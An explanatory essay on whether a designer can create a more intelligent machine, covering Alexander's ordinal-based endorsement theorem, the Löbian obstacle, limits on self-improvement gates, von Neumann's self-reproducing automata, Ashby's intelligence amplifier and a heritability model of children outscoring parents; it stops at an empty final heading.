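Alexander looked for a simple mathematical object that captures the ability of machines to create machines. He defined the smallest set of programs in which a program belongs if and only if everything it prints also belongs. He defined the whole set at once because a program that prints programs isn't enough, since those programs may print nothing, and a program that prints program-printing programs only moves the problem one step along. "Smallest" excludes oddities such as a program that prints only itself. If you run a member of the set, run any program it prints, and continue in the same way, you always reach a program that prints nothing.

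Each member has a level, which is the smallest number greater than the level of everything it prints.

| What the program prints | Its level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The level-0 program | 1 |
| The level-1 program | 2 |
| One program of every finite level, forever | ω |
| The level-ω program | ω + 1 |

These levels are *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes right after all the finite numbers. An ordinal is *computable* if it is the level of some program in the family.

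The trick that reached level ω can be repeated from there. A program that prints programs of levels ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on has level ω·2, and a program that automates the jumps from ω to ω·2 to ω·3 and so on has level ω². Each trick eventually reaches a limit, and going further takes a new idea. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* conjectures that every such idea requires strictly greater intelligence than the ones before it.

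No program can print all the members of the family and nothing else. Such a program would belong to the family, so it would have to print itself, and its level would have to be higher than its own level, which is impossible. Every machine therefore has levels it can't reach, which makes the levels suitable for comparing machines.

An agent's intelligence level depends on the mathematical truths it would list as known if it had unlimited time and no input. This intelligence level is the smallest ordinal greater than the level of every program the agent knows to be in the family. An agent that recognises a program at each finite level but never thinks of the one at ω has an intelligence level of ω.

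### Why the designer ranks higher

One agent *totally endorses* another if it knows the other's code and also knows that whatever the other claims to know is true. Alexander's theorem says that an agent always has a higher level than any agent it totally endorses. Call the designer X and its creation Y:

1. Left alone, Y would list all the members of the family that it can recognise. Since Y is a machine, some program P prints exactly that list.
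2. X knows Y's code, so X can write P. It pastes Y's code into a general program for simulating agents, and it doesn't have to run the result.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is in the family.
4. By the definition of the family, P is in it too, and X knows this.
5. The level of P is the smallest ordinal greater than everything on Y's list, which is Y's own intelligence level. X's level is greater than that of any program X knows to be in the family, so it is greater than Y's.

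X's level is always at least one higher than Y's. If Y has level ω, for instance, then P also has level ω, and X has a level of at least ω + 1.

The idea behind the proof is older. The 2019 paper quotes the logician Kurt Gödel, who said that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures" because they have only the properties he gave them. This resembles Descartes's principle, but it is about knowledge instead of reality.

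The theorem also implies that no agent of this kind can totally endorse itself, since its level would then be higher than its own level. The logician William Reinhardt had already shown that an ideal mechanical knower can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

An obvious objection is that a machine can print a copy of itself, and Alexander accepts that it can. But by Reinhardt's result, a machine that knows its own code can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself. The theorem therefore still holds, but the strict claim doesn't, because the copy has exactly the same level as the original. An agent with little mathematics could also create its superior by copying out the code of a far more advanced agent. Even on Alexander's own measure, the strict claim holds only for creations that the creator can know to be truthful.

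### Chains of designers

A descending sequence of ordinals always ends. From level 5, there are at most five steps down. From ω, the first step must be to a finite number, which can be as large as you like. If that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain. An endless chain of agents, each totally endorsing the next, would need an endless descending sequence of levels, so no such chain exists.

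This corollary doesn't mention the intelligence measure, and Alexander offers it to readers who reject that measure. He argued in 2019 that the corollary seems to disprove an intelligence explosion, or at least to limit it severely. But for those readers, it limits only the length of the chain, and it doesn't rule out a thousand generations or even a billion. A thousand might be more than enough for an explosion.

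The theorem also allows one designer to keep improving its products. The same paper describes a master agent that forever designs better and better agents, all less intelligent than itself. A master at level ω could make agents at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on without running out of levels below its own.

### Two designers with secrets

In 2020 Alexander presented the corollary as a version of the Knight–Darwin law, the biological principle that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. Charles Darwin noticed that even plants that normally fertilise themselves sometimes cross with others, for example when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen. In Alexander's version, a line of truthful machines cannot continue forever if each machine creates the next while knowing the new machine's code and knowing that it is truthful.

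Two designers can escape this limit if they trust each other and each writes half of a new machine's code, keeping that half secret from the other. Both can then trust the machine without either knowing its full code, so the theorem no longer requires the machine's level to be below theirs. The machine might therefore be more intelligent than its designers, but the argument doesn't show that it will be.

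Secrecy does not make the new machine more capable, however. If one designer later read the other half of the code and still knew the machine to be truthful, the theorem would apply again and put that designer above the machine. The designer would have moved ahead by learning something from the code, since the machine would be just as capable as before. The loophole therefore depends on each designer lacking knowledge that the other has.

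The collaborators must also be independent. If one machine created both of them, and could work out the code and truthfulness of their joint creation from the collaborators' own code and truthfulness, that creation would rank below the original machine. Alexander therefore suggests that people who want capable machines should build many different kinds, and that people who fear losing control might build only one. This advice assumes that real machines will know as much about their creations as his idealised ones do.

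### How much designers know

Alexander argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent creation should design it not to believe falsehoods, at least about mathematics. But the theorem requires the designer to know that the creation is truthful, and a designer can aim for truthfulness without knowing whether it has succeeded. The theorem also applies only to agents that are truthful themselves. Human engineers hold some false beliefs, and the language models they train make false statements, so neither fits the theorem as it stands.

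In machine learning, a model's truthfulness is usually harder to know than its code. A company that trains a model has all its parameters on file, and in that sense knows the code completely, but it can't tell from the file whether everything the model will say is true.

Alexander extends the theorem to designs that involve chance. If a designer picks one of a thousand possible successors at random, and knows that whichever it picks will be truthful, then it must know that all thousand are truthful, so each has a lower level than the designer. Selection usually doesn't meet this condition, because the maker can't be sure that the candidates are truthful, and a test shows only that the winner answered the test questions correctly.

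A creation may also learn things after its creator has finished with it. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* answers that someone could tell the creator exactly what the creation has observed, and the creation would then be compared with this better-informed creator. For example, a trustworthy mathematics professor might tell the creation that a certain program belongs to the family. A creator who hears the same thing and also trusts the professor may remain more intelligent than the creation. If the creator never hears it, the theorem no longer guarantees that the creator is more intelligent.

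The measure also leaves out most of what people call intelligence. Deep Blue, for example, would score zero because it proved no theorems. Alexander grants that a machine could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals, and that some very intelligent people don't know what ordinals are. He defends the ladder as a test of pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise, and says that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what it measures.

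The measure also doesn't account for time. Alexander accepts that a creation may be so much faster than its creator that the creator could never feasibly simulate it. Successive generations may look more and more practical while their mathematical knowledge declines. For example, an engineer who has the code of a brilliant mathematical machine, and knows that the machine is truthful, can put that code inside a short program. The engineer then gets credit for everything the machine could ever discover, plus one more level. In practice, the engineer may be unable to find any of those results without running the machine. For most purposes the machine would be the better mathematician, although the engineer has the higher level.

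### The Löbian obstacle

Designers that rely on formal proof face a related difficulty called the *Löbian obstacle*, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013, in a paper on machines that build successors that share their axioms.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates the problem with a machine that may act only when it has proved a certain sentence A. The machine builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same formal system that the machine uses. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude that A is provable in the system. To conclude that A is true, it would also need to know that whatever the system proves is true, and the system can't establish that about itself.

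The reason is easiest to see with a false sentence, such as 0 = 1. Suppose the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". It can also prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it could prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. Löb's theorem extends the result to every sentence A by showing that such a system can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can prove A.

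A successor with stronger axioms is no easier to trust, because its proofs include all the proofs of the weaker system. A designer can, however, prove that a sufficiently weaker successor is sound, so formal trust goes from stronger systems to weaker ones, as in Alexander's theorem. Trust here is a form of knowledge, and anyone who knows that a system is sound knows something the system can't prove. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, find a similar conflict between accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning, under strict mathematical definitions of all three.

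The obstacle doesn't stop the machine from building the assistant, or the assistant from finding proofs that the machine would never have found. The machine can check the assistant's full proof of A line by line. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the machine can safely use proofs from an assistant that is much better at mathematics. Weaver points out that this fails when the proof is astronomically long. The machine may have a short argument that it could prove A, yet be unable to carry out the proof.

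### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to change the machine's instructions so that it may act when it proves "A is provable", as well as when it proves A. This solves the assistant's case, but Weaver shows that other cases remain. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Either half should be enough to permit the action, but the machine still can't act because its instructions require a proof of one half or the other.

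Weaver's remedy replaces truth with *assertibility*, which means having a perfect rational justification. His rules let a machine infer "A is assertible" from A, but include no general rule for the reverse. A system with these rules can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. A machine allowed to act on assertible sentences can therefore rely on an assistant that uses the same system. But it has to give up some ordinary logic, including the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not.

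*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a different approach, *logical induction*, which gives up certainty. It assigns prices to mathematical sentences, as if they were shares, and adjusts them as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Before any proof is available, an agent can use these prices as its confidence in what another program will do.

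*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. That removes an objection but doesn't show that such agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches demanding conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would keep its important properties if it could rewrite itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes one of these conditions but can give only a weaker guarantee, because any error in the agent's knowledge of which future action is best carries over in full.

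A real designer also can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, or it would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the Vingean principle. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the designer must therefore reason about its successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares study formal proof as a model of such reasoning, though they think real machines are unlikely to rely on it entirely.

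### Testing improvements without complete proof

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic gate could at least accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. They require the gate to give an answer every time, and they prove that no such gate exists:

1. Let the current program print 0. A replacement counts as better only if it prints 1.
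2. Write a replacement that contains the gate and runs it on the replacement's own code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to themselves in this way.
3. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement prints 0. If the gate rejects it, the replacement prints 1.
4. The gate has therefore either accepted something that is no better or rejected a real improvement.

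Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If it were wrong at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority answer, giving the perfect gate that the proof rules out. Looking for just one improvement in a list of proposals fails too, because whoever writes the list can include a replacement that reverses the search's result.

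These theorems limit how much improvement a designer can certify in advance, but they don't rule out improvement. A gate that accepts only replacements that come with a proof can avoid every bad one, though it will miss some good ones. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that self-modifying systems work this way, with each change carrying a proof that it preserves the required properties. Such a proof covers particular properties of a program, which is much less than knowing that everything the program will ever assert is true. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the formal obstacles limit recursive self-improvement without excluding it.

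A gate can also consider a fixed number of proposed replacements, run each for a fixed number of steps, and identify without error any that score higher within those limits. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of replacements in which this limited score rises every time while the true score falls. A designer that relies on tests may therefore fail to notice that its machines are getting worse, or be unable to prove that they are getting better.

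Engineers already build self-modifying programs this way. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions that score higher on software engineering tests. They found that a version's score can be a poor guide to how much it will improve by modifying itself further.

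## Is there a level of complexity above which a builder can make something more complex than itself?

Alexander's idealised designers rank above every machine that they fully understand and trust, however advanced the designers are. But in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, John von Neumann proposed that builders below some critical size can make only things simpler than themselves, while larger builders can make their equals or superiors. If he was right, the strict claim holds only for machines below that size.

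### Von Neumann's puzzle

Von Neumann noticed that two contradictory statements both seem obvious. One is that machines make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, as well as instructions for building it. The other is that living things can maintain or increase their complexity over generations. They produce offspring of their own kind, and today's organisms descend from much simpler ones. Von Neumann found it inconceivable that those ancestors had contained a description of their distant descendants.

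He compared builders by their "complication", which he admitted was a vague concept. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* quotes him as explaining that an object's complication is "how involved its purposive operations are", not how involved the object itself is. A tangle of ten thousand wires is involved, but it has almost no complication because it can't do anything. Complication is therefore closer to intelligence as performance than to Kolmogorov complexity.

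He argued that both statements are true, but of builders of different sizes. An automaton with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build automata less complex than itself. Above that minimum, it can build others at least as complex as itself, and the process, if properly arranged, can become "explosive", with each automaton building more capable ones. He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of parts if the builders consist of one or two dozen kinds of simple part, though he said he had no good estimate.

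The idea spread quickly. A forum comment, *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good’s intelligence explosion*, quotes the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who wrote that people naturally suppose a machine can't build a second machine that requires a greater specification than its own, but that in a sufficiently complex machine "this limitation disappears". If "specification" means the shortest description, he was wrong about closed systems, because the bound on Kolmogorov complexity applies to programs of every size. The limitation can disappear only for complexity in von Neumann's sense, or when the machine receives input from outside.

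### The self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann wanted to find out whether a machine can only build things simpler than itself, so he designed an automaton that builds a complete copy of itself. It floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. One version used eight kinds of part: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle, an organ that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. He left the question of how to supply energy for later.

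A machine that works from plans it carries inside it faces an infinite regress if it tries to build a complete copy of itself. It needs plans of everything it contains, including the plans, so the plans must include plans of the plans, and so on.

A machine could instead inspect itself and copy what it finds. Von Neumann thought this would be much harder, because a machine's parts connect in every direction and it is difficult to keep track of which ones the inspection has already covered. A simple chain is easy to copy, link by link. He therefore put the description on a chain and used it in two ways. The automaton has four components:

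- The constructor, A, reads a chain that describes any machine X and builds X from loose parts. It uses up the chain as it works.
- The copier, B, turns any chain into two identical chains without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- The description, written φ(A + B + C), is a chain that describes the constructor, copier and controller, but not itself.

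Reproduction takes three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the description into two copies.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one copy and builds a new A + B + C, destroying that copy in the process.
3. The controller attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts them both loose.

The offspring is complete, but its parent no longer has a description. If the copier makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one and reproduce again.

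The regress never starts, because the description doesn't have to describe itself. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The design also avoids circularity, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any machine X, and only then chose A + B + C as the X. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways: they build proteins from its sequence and copy it when they divide. Von Neumann gave his lectures more than three years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

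Neither the constructor nor the copier can do this alone. The constructor needs a description as complex as the machine it builds, and two copies of a description are no more complex than one. Von Neumann remarked that someone who had seen only these two components could still believe that complexity always decreases when one machine builds another. But the two components, combined with the controller and the description, produce an exact equal, so the strict claim is false in his model.

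### From an equal to a superior

Refuting the equality claim requires the automaton to produce something better than itself. Von Neumann added a machine, D, which can be anything and plays no part in reproduction. If the description covers A + B + C + D, the offspring has its own D. He then considered what happens when chance alters one element.

| Where the change occurs | Usual result |
|---|---|
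| In A, B or C itself | The automaton can't reproduce completely |
| In the part of the description that covers A, B or C | The offspring is sterile |
| In the part of the description that covers D | The offspring reproduces normally and passes on the altered D |

Suppose D is an arm that gathers loose parts, and the description gives its number of segments in binary as 011, which is 3. If a random change flips the leftmost digit, it becomes 111, which is 7. The offspring has a longer arm, gathers parts faster and passes the longer arm on to its own offspring. The parent contained no plan for a longer arm, and nobody worked out that one would be useful. Flipping either of the other digits would have shortened the arm to one or two segments, so most of these changes make the offspring worse. Improvement over many generations therefore also requires natural selection, through which automata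 with better arms leave more offspring.

The random change comes from outside the automaton's program, so the bound on Kolmogorov complexity doesn't rule this out. If the description has a million digits, flipping one at random can add about 20 bits, the number needed to specify which digit changed.

### What von Neumann proved and what he asserted

In a manuscript from 1952 and 1953, von Neumann replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. He set out to prove that an automaton on this grid can build other automata, that a single automaton can build any of a very broad class, and that an automaton can build a copy of itself. He also asked whether construction can progress from simpler automata to more complicated and more efficient ones. He wrote that this question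 first needed to be stated more clearly, especially the meaning of "efficient". He never finished the manuscript, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it for publication in 1966.

In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published a working version of von Neumann's automaton. Its grid has 32 states per cell, slightly more than the original. The machine occupies 6,329 cells and its description another 145,315, and making one copy takes about 63 billion steps. In 2008 William Buckley published versions that reproduce on von Neumann's original grid.

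Von Neumann asserted, but didn't prove, that there is a critical size. A design that reproduces itself shows that a machine of that size can build something as complex as itself, but it doesn't show that every smaller machine can build only simpler things. He also thought that something like his claim would hold even if complexity were just the number of parts. Taken literally, that is false, because a small machine that repeats a single step could join a million simple switches into a chain that passes signals along, with far more parts than its builder.

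The critical size also depends on how much the surroundings contribute. McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, quotes an example from Burks, a grid in which a cell switches on whenever one of its neighbours is on. A single "on" cell then "reproduces" in every direction, but only because the grid's rules do all the copying. Burks wanted to exclude such cases by requiring that a self-reproducing automaton also be a Turing machine. Gabor Herman answered in 1973 with cells that spread just as trivially but could each take part in universal computation. Christopher Langton then proposed that the automaton must copy its description and decode it separately. His own small loop-shaped automaton meets that requirement, but McMullin suggests that it is trivial too.

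McMullin thinks these attempts addressed the wrong problem. He reads von Neumann as asking how machines can build more complex machines in a general and open-ended way. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, agrees that self-replication alone was not the aim, since crystals replicate without becoming more complex. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of self-replicating machines, adds that von Neumann wanted the machines to perform other useful tasks, which could become more complex as the machines evolved.

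According to McMullin, a solution to this problem would be a family of constructing machines, ranging from simple to very complex, that are all linked by mutations. Von Neumann's design comes close to supplying one. Since D can be any machine, there is a self-reproducing automaton for every D, and a series of small changes to the description leads from a simple D to an elaborate one. Each automaton along the way can still reproduce, provided that its D doesn't interfere. This is a strong reply to the claim that logic forbids a machine from having descendants more complex than itself.

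It doesn't follow that such descendants will appear. McMullin notes that a family in which every machine reproduces is necessary for natural selection but not sufficient. Nothing in the design gives complex automata an advantage over simple ones, and the automata on the grid are so fragile that most random changes destroy them. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) quotes Langton's hope that large colonies of self-reproducing automata, with variation in the part of the description that codes for "the extra machinery", would be a sufficient basis for evolution. Evoloops, later relatives of Langton's loops, evolve to some extent, but not towards ever greater complexity.

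### Ashby's chess player

In 1952 Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and answered that it could if it learned from its own experience. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his papers with an editor's introduction, relates the question to the argument from design, which infers a divine designer from the supposedly self-evident principle that a machine can't show more design than its designer put in. The introduction adds that, when it was written, programs were already beating their programmers at chess and one had just defeated the world backgammon champion.

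Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) explains how to build a machine that can solve problems its designer can't. Ashby answers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so "can do no more than he can". He suggests that medieval engineers must have argued similarly that no machine could amplify a man's strength, since it can't give out more work than someone puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but burning it can release far more energy than he spends lifting it.

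Ashby thought that selection could work in two stages too. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates thousands of stones from the soil. In another example, a man who knows of only two plumbers chooses one, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

Candidates are easy to produce. Ashby calculated that an equation of 13 symbols takes about 73 binary digits to write down. If we count one digit each time a collision turns a molecule left or right, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that equation more than 100,000 times a second. They produce every false equation of the same length just as often. He concluded that a genius is remarkable for rejecting bad ideas rather than for producing new ones.

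Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, worked by rejection. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and it was at rest only when all four needles were stable at their central positions. Otherwise it changed its internal connections, drawing on about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He had arranged for the machine to keep changing until it reached a combination that stabilised the needles, without working out beforehand which ones would.

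He also proved that if such a system as a whole settles into a permanent state, that state meets the designer's condition. He concluded that systems of this kind "are not bounded by the powers of their designers". But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will ever settle, or do so in a reasonable time.

### A worked example of amplification

Suppose a safe has six dials, each numbered 0 to 9, so only one combination in a million opens it. A woman who doesn't know the combination builds a machine that tries the combinations in random order and stops when the door opens. If she chose this stopping rule from four she had considered, she made a 2-bit selection. The machine selects one combination from a million, which is a 19.9-bit selection. On average it needs about 500,000 tries, or 14 hours at ten tries a second.

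The additional bits come from the safe. Each time the door stays shut, the machine rules out one combination. Over the whole search, the results add up to 19.9 bits of information, or about 0.00004 bits per try. Ashby pointed out that selection is fastest when each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty such answers would be enough to find the combination.

Searching for one component at a time can save nearly as much work. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, the machine needs at most 60 tries and 33 on average. In Ashby's example, a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each. Testing every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe. If the solver can test each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 tests, which takes a little over a day at one test a second.

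For most problems, some answers are better than others and the test is imperfect. Suppose the strengths of randomly generated bridge designs follow a bell curve with an average of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10. An engineer who can pick a design stronger than 98 per cent of them gets a bridge that holds about 120 tonnes. If the test is accurate, a machine that tests a thousand random designs and keeps the strongest gets about 132 tonnes on average, and one that tests a million gets about 149. If the test scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with the real strengths, the best-scoring design of a million holds about 124 tonnes on average. If the test measures something irrelevant, such as the colour of the paint, the average is 100 tonnes however many designs the machine tries.

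### The law of requisite variety

Amplification by selection still has a limit, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the *law of requisite variety*. The law concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances to keep outcomes within bounds. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same, then D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R different outcomes. For example, if a greenhouse faces 64 kinds of weather and its heater has eight settings, the heater can't reduce the number of possible temperatures below eight.

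The machine that opens safes also needs enough variety. If three of its six fingers jam, it can turn only half of the dials and produce only a thousand combinations, so it will open at most one safe in a thousand, however cleverly it searches. Even with a million settings available, its final setting has to match the particular safe, so it must receive about 20 bits of information about that safe or already have them.

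The law applies equally to brains and machines, but it doesn't limit a machine to its designer's variety, because a source of noise can supply the variety and the safe can supply the information. Amplification doesn't require a critical size either, since it can begin with something as simple as a garden sieve.

Ashby hoped that such machines would solve social and economic problems. One of his examples was to find a stable organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. This example shows a weakness of the method, because the designer still has to state what counts as a solution, and forced labour could meet all three conditions. Ashby also imagined an amplifier that would give its user an IQ of a million, although IQ scores rank people against one another and so cannot meaningfully be multiplied.

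### A threshold of introspection for language models

In the preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that self-improving AI faces a threshold like von Neumann's. They note that language models that revise their own work often stop improving after a few rounds. They explain this by arguing that lasting self-improvement without outside help requires *introspection*, meaning the ability to simulate one's own operation and use the results to decide what to change, not conscious experience.

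One construction starts from a program with the same layout as von Neumann's automaton, but with a simulator in place of the constructor and a supervisor in place of the controller. The program recovers its own code from a stored description, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor. Kleene's theorem on programs that refer to themselves guarantees that such a program exists.

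Zhang and colleagues prove several theorems about these idealised programs:

- Starting from one of them, some finite series of self-modifications leads to any program whatever.
- A finite program that can compute and carry out every possible edit to itself, without anyone supplying its code, must contain a description of itself and a way to read it.
- No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement, a result similar to the one Moser and colleagues proved.
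- With a suitable evaluator and modifier, the programs behave like Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which rewrites itself only after proving that doing so is better than continuing to search.

These theorems are about what a program can change, and most have little to do with whether it gets better. In the proof of the first, the evaluator accepts every change, and the program works through all possible texts until it reaches the target, which could be a very capable program or one that does nothing. Only the comparison with the Gödel machine guarantees improvement, and it requires consistent axioms and a formal definition of the program's goals.

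The threshold is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues state that below some level of introspection, improvement stalls or reverses, and that crossing it may make lasting self-improvement possible. They have no numerical measure of this level for language models. They judge that current models show only "quasi-introspection", because the evidence doesn't show that the models can read and change all their own parameters, and because the models' reports about themselves may repeat patterns in their training text. In one experiment they cite, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, but another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage.

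The analogy with von Neumann is weakest in its treatment of chance. Zhang and colleagues place blind mutation in his degenerative range, below the threshold. But as they explain earlier in the same paper, an automaton above the threshold in von Neumann's model can have offspring more capable than itself because of random changes to its description. Those automata improve over generations without simulating themselves or predicting the effect of any change.

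Their threshold also concerns independence more than ability. They place any system that relies on outside tests below it, even if the system keeps improving. A program that rewrites itself and keeps the versions that score best on someone else's benchmark could therefore surpass its makers without crossing the threshold.

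## Do human children refute the claim?

Von Neumann thought it obvious that living things can have descendants more complex than themselves. Ordinary human parents have children as intelligent as they are, and some have children who are more intelligent. If having a child counts as creating an intelligence, the strict claim and the equality claim are both false.

### How often children outscore their parents

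A standard model from genetics gives a rough estimate. IQ tests have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that comes from genetic differences between people. If the heritability of IQ is 0.6, children on average keep 60 per cent of their parents' distance from the population average:

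expected score = 100 + 0.6 × (parents' average − 100)

Two parents who both score 130 are 30 points above average, so their children's expected score is 118. Individual children's scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.6²/2), or about 13.6 points, so about 19 per cent of these children score above 130. If both parents score 100, the expected score is also 100, and half of the children exceed both parents.

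Nearly half of the variation among children whose parents have the same scores comes from differences in their surroundings, luck and errors in the test. More than a third comes from which of their parents' genes they happen to inherit. The rest arises because parents' scores are an imperfect guide to their genes.

Across all couples, the model implies that about 30 per cent of children outscore both parents. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) introduces its discussion of an intelligence explosion by quoting Homer: "Sons are seldom as good men as their fathers". The model's results fit this line when the father is outstanding. If he scores 130 and the mother 100, only about 6 per cent of their children outscore him. But "seldom" still allows exceptions, which the strict and equality claims rule out.

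### Heritability and the model's assumptions

The value of 0.6 is an assumption. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) cites heritability estimates of about 0.6 to 0.8 for general intelligence, from studies of twins and other siblings. Heritability also changes with age. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* gives about 0.2 in infancy and 0.6 in adulthood, and *Longitudinal associations between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status are partially genetic* gives values from as low as 0.2 in early childhood to 0.8 in late adulthood. Heritability depends on circumstances too. *Socioeconomic context influences the heritability of child cortical structure* reports 0.57 for children's general cognitive ability, with higher values among children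 from better-off families.

Estimates based only on common single-letter differences in DNA are much lower. Van den Berg and colleagues obtained values between 0.16 and 0.23, depending on how they combined the test scores. These methods miss the effects of many rare variants, so they do not estimate the total.

The table shows how the model's results change with heritability.

| Heritability | Expected score if both parents score 130 | Share of those children above 130 | Share of all children who outscore both parents |
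|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 106 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 112 | 11% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 118 | 19% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 124 | 31% | 28% |

The choice matters a great deal for the children of very bright parents, but hardly at all for the population as a whole.

The model also assumes that the effects of genes add up, that scores follow a bell curve with the same average in both generations, that people choose partners without regard to intelligence, and that parents affect their children's scores only through their genes. None of these assumptions is exactly true. For instance, people tend to choose partners who resemble them. If partners' scores have a correlation of 0.4, the share of children scoring above 130 falls from 19 to about 18 per cent.

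Test error is a more serious problem. When people take the reasoning test used by van den Berg and colleagues twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.6. Some children therefore outscore their parents only by chance. A defender of the strict claim could argue that chance explains every case, and that all children are really slightly less intelligent than their parents.

But small losses would add up. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, or about 10,000 generations. If every generation had been a hundredth of an IQ point less intelligent than the one before, the first humans would have been 100 points above us on today's scale, and nothing in the archaeological record suggests that they were.

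### Does having a child count as creating an intelligence?

A defender of the claim can accept all this and reply that parents don't create their child's intelligence. They only start the process that produces it, which they neither designed nor understand. Descartes similarly denied that his parents had made him as a thinking thing. Kevin Kelly explains the intuition behind the claim using puppets and statues, which, unlike children, people make deliberately, part by part.

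This reply leaves the defender with two options:

- If reproduction counts as creation, people have created their equals and superiors many times, and the strict and equality claims are false.
- If reproduction doesn't count, the claims are only about design. The defender then needs an argument that applies to design but not to reproduction.

The second law of thermodynamics and the theorems about communication channels cannot supply that argument, because they apply whether or not anyone planned the result. If either prevented an engineer from building a machine more intelligent than herself, it would also prevent her from having a more intelligent child.

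Alexander's theorem does distinguish the two cases, because it applies only when a lone creator knows its creation's code and knows that the creation is truthful. Human parents meet neither condition, since they pass on DNA without reading it and can't be sure that their children will believe only true things. Children are therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, but a defender of the claim can use it only for creators who know this much about what they make.

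Limiting the claim to design also makes it less relevant to AI. If parents don't count as creators because they don't understand how their child's brain works, engineers who train a neural network don't count either, since they don't choose its individual connection strengths or know what most of them do.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing compared building thinking machines to having children. He was answering the objection that thinking requires a soul, which only God can create. Turing replied that people who built such machines would no more usurp God's power than people who have children do. In both cases, they would only be providing a home for a soul that God had made. The comparison doesn't prove that the two activities are alike in every respect, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that one is physically possible and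 the other isn't.

Another way to save the claim is to credit parents with whatever their children achieve. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky mocks this reasoning by quipping that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. Pauline Einstein was a talented pianist, but she didn't discover relativity. Yudkowsky adds that even if a planet's whole future ecology were implicit in one self-replicating strand of RNA, the ecology could still do far more than the strand in the same time.

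### What parents pass on

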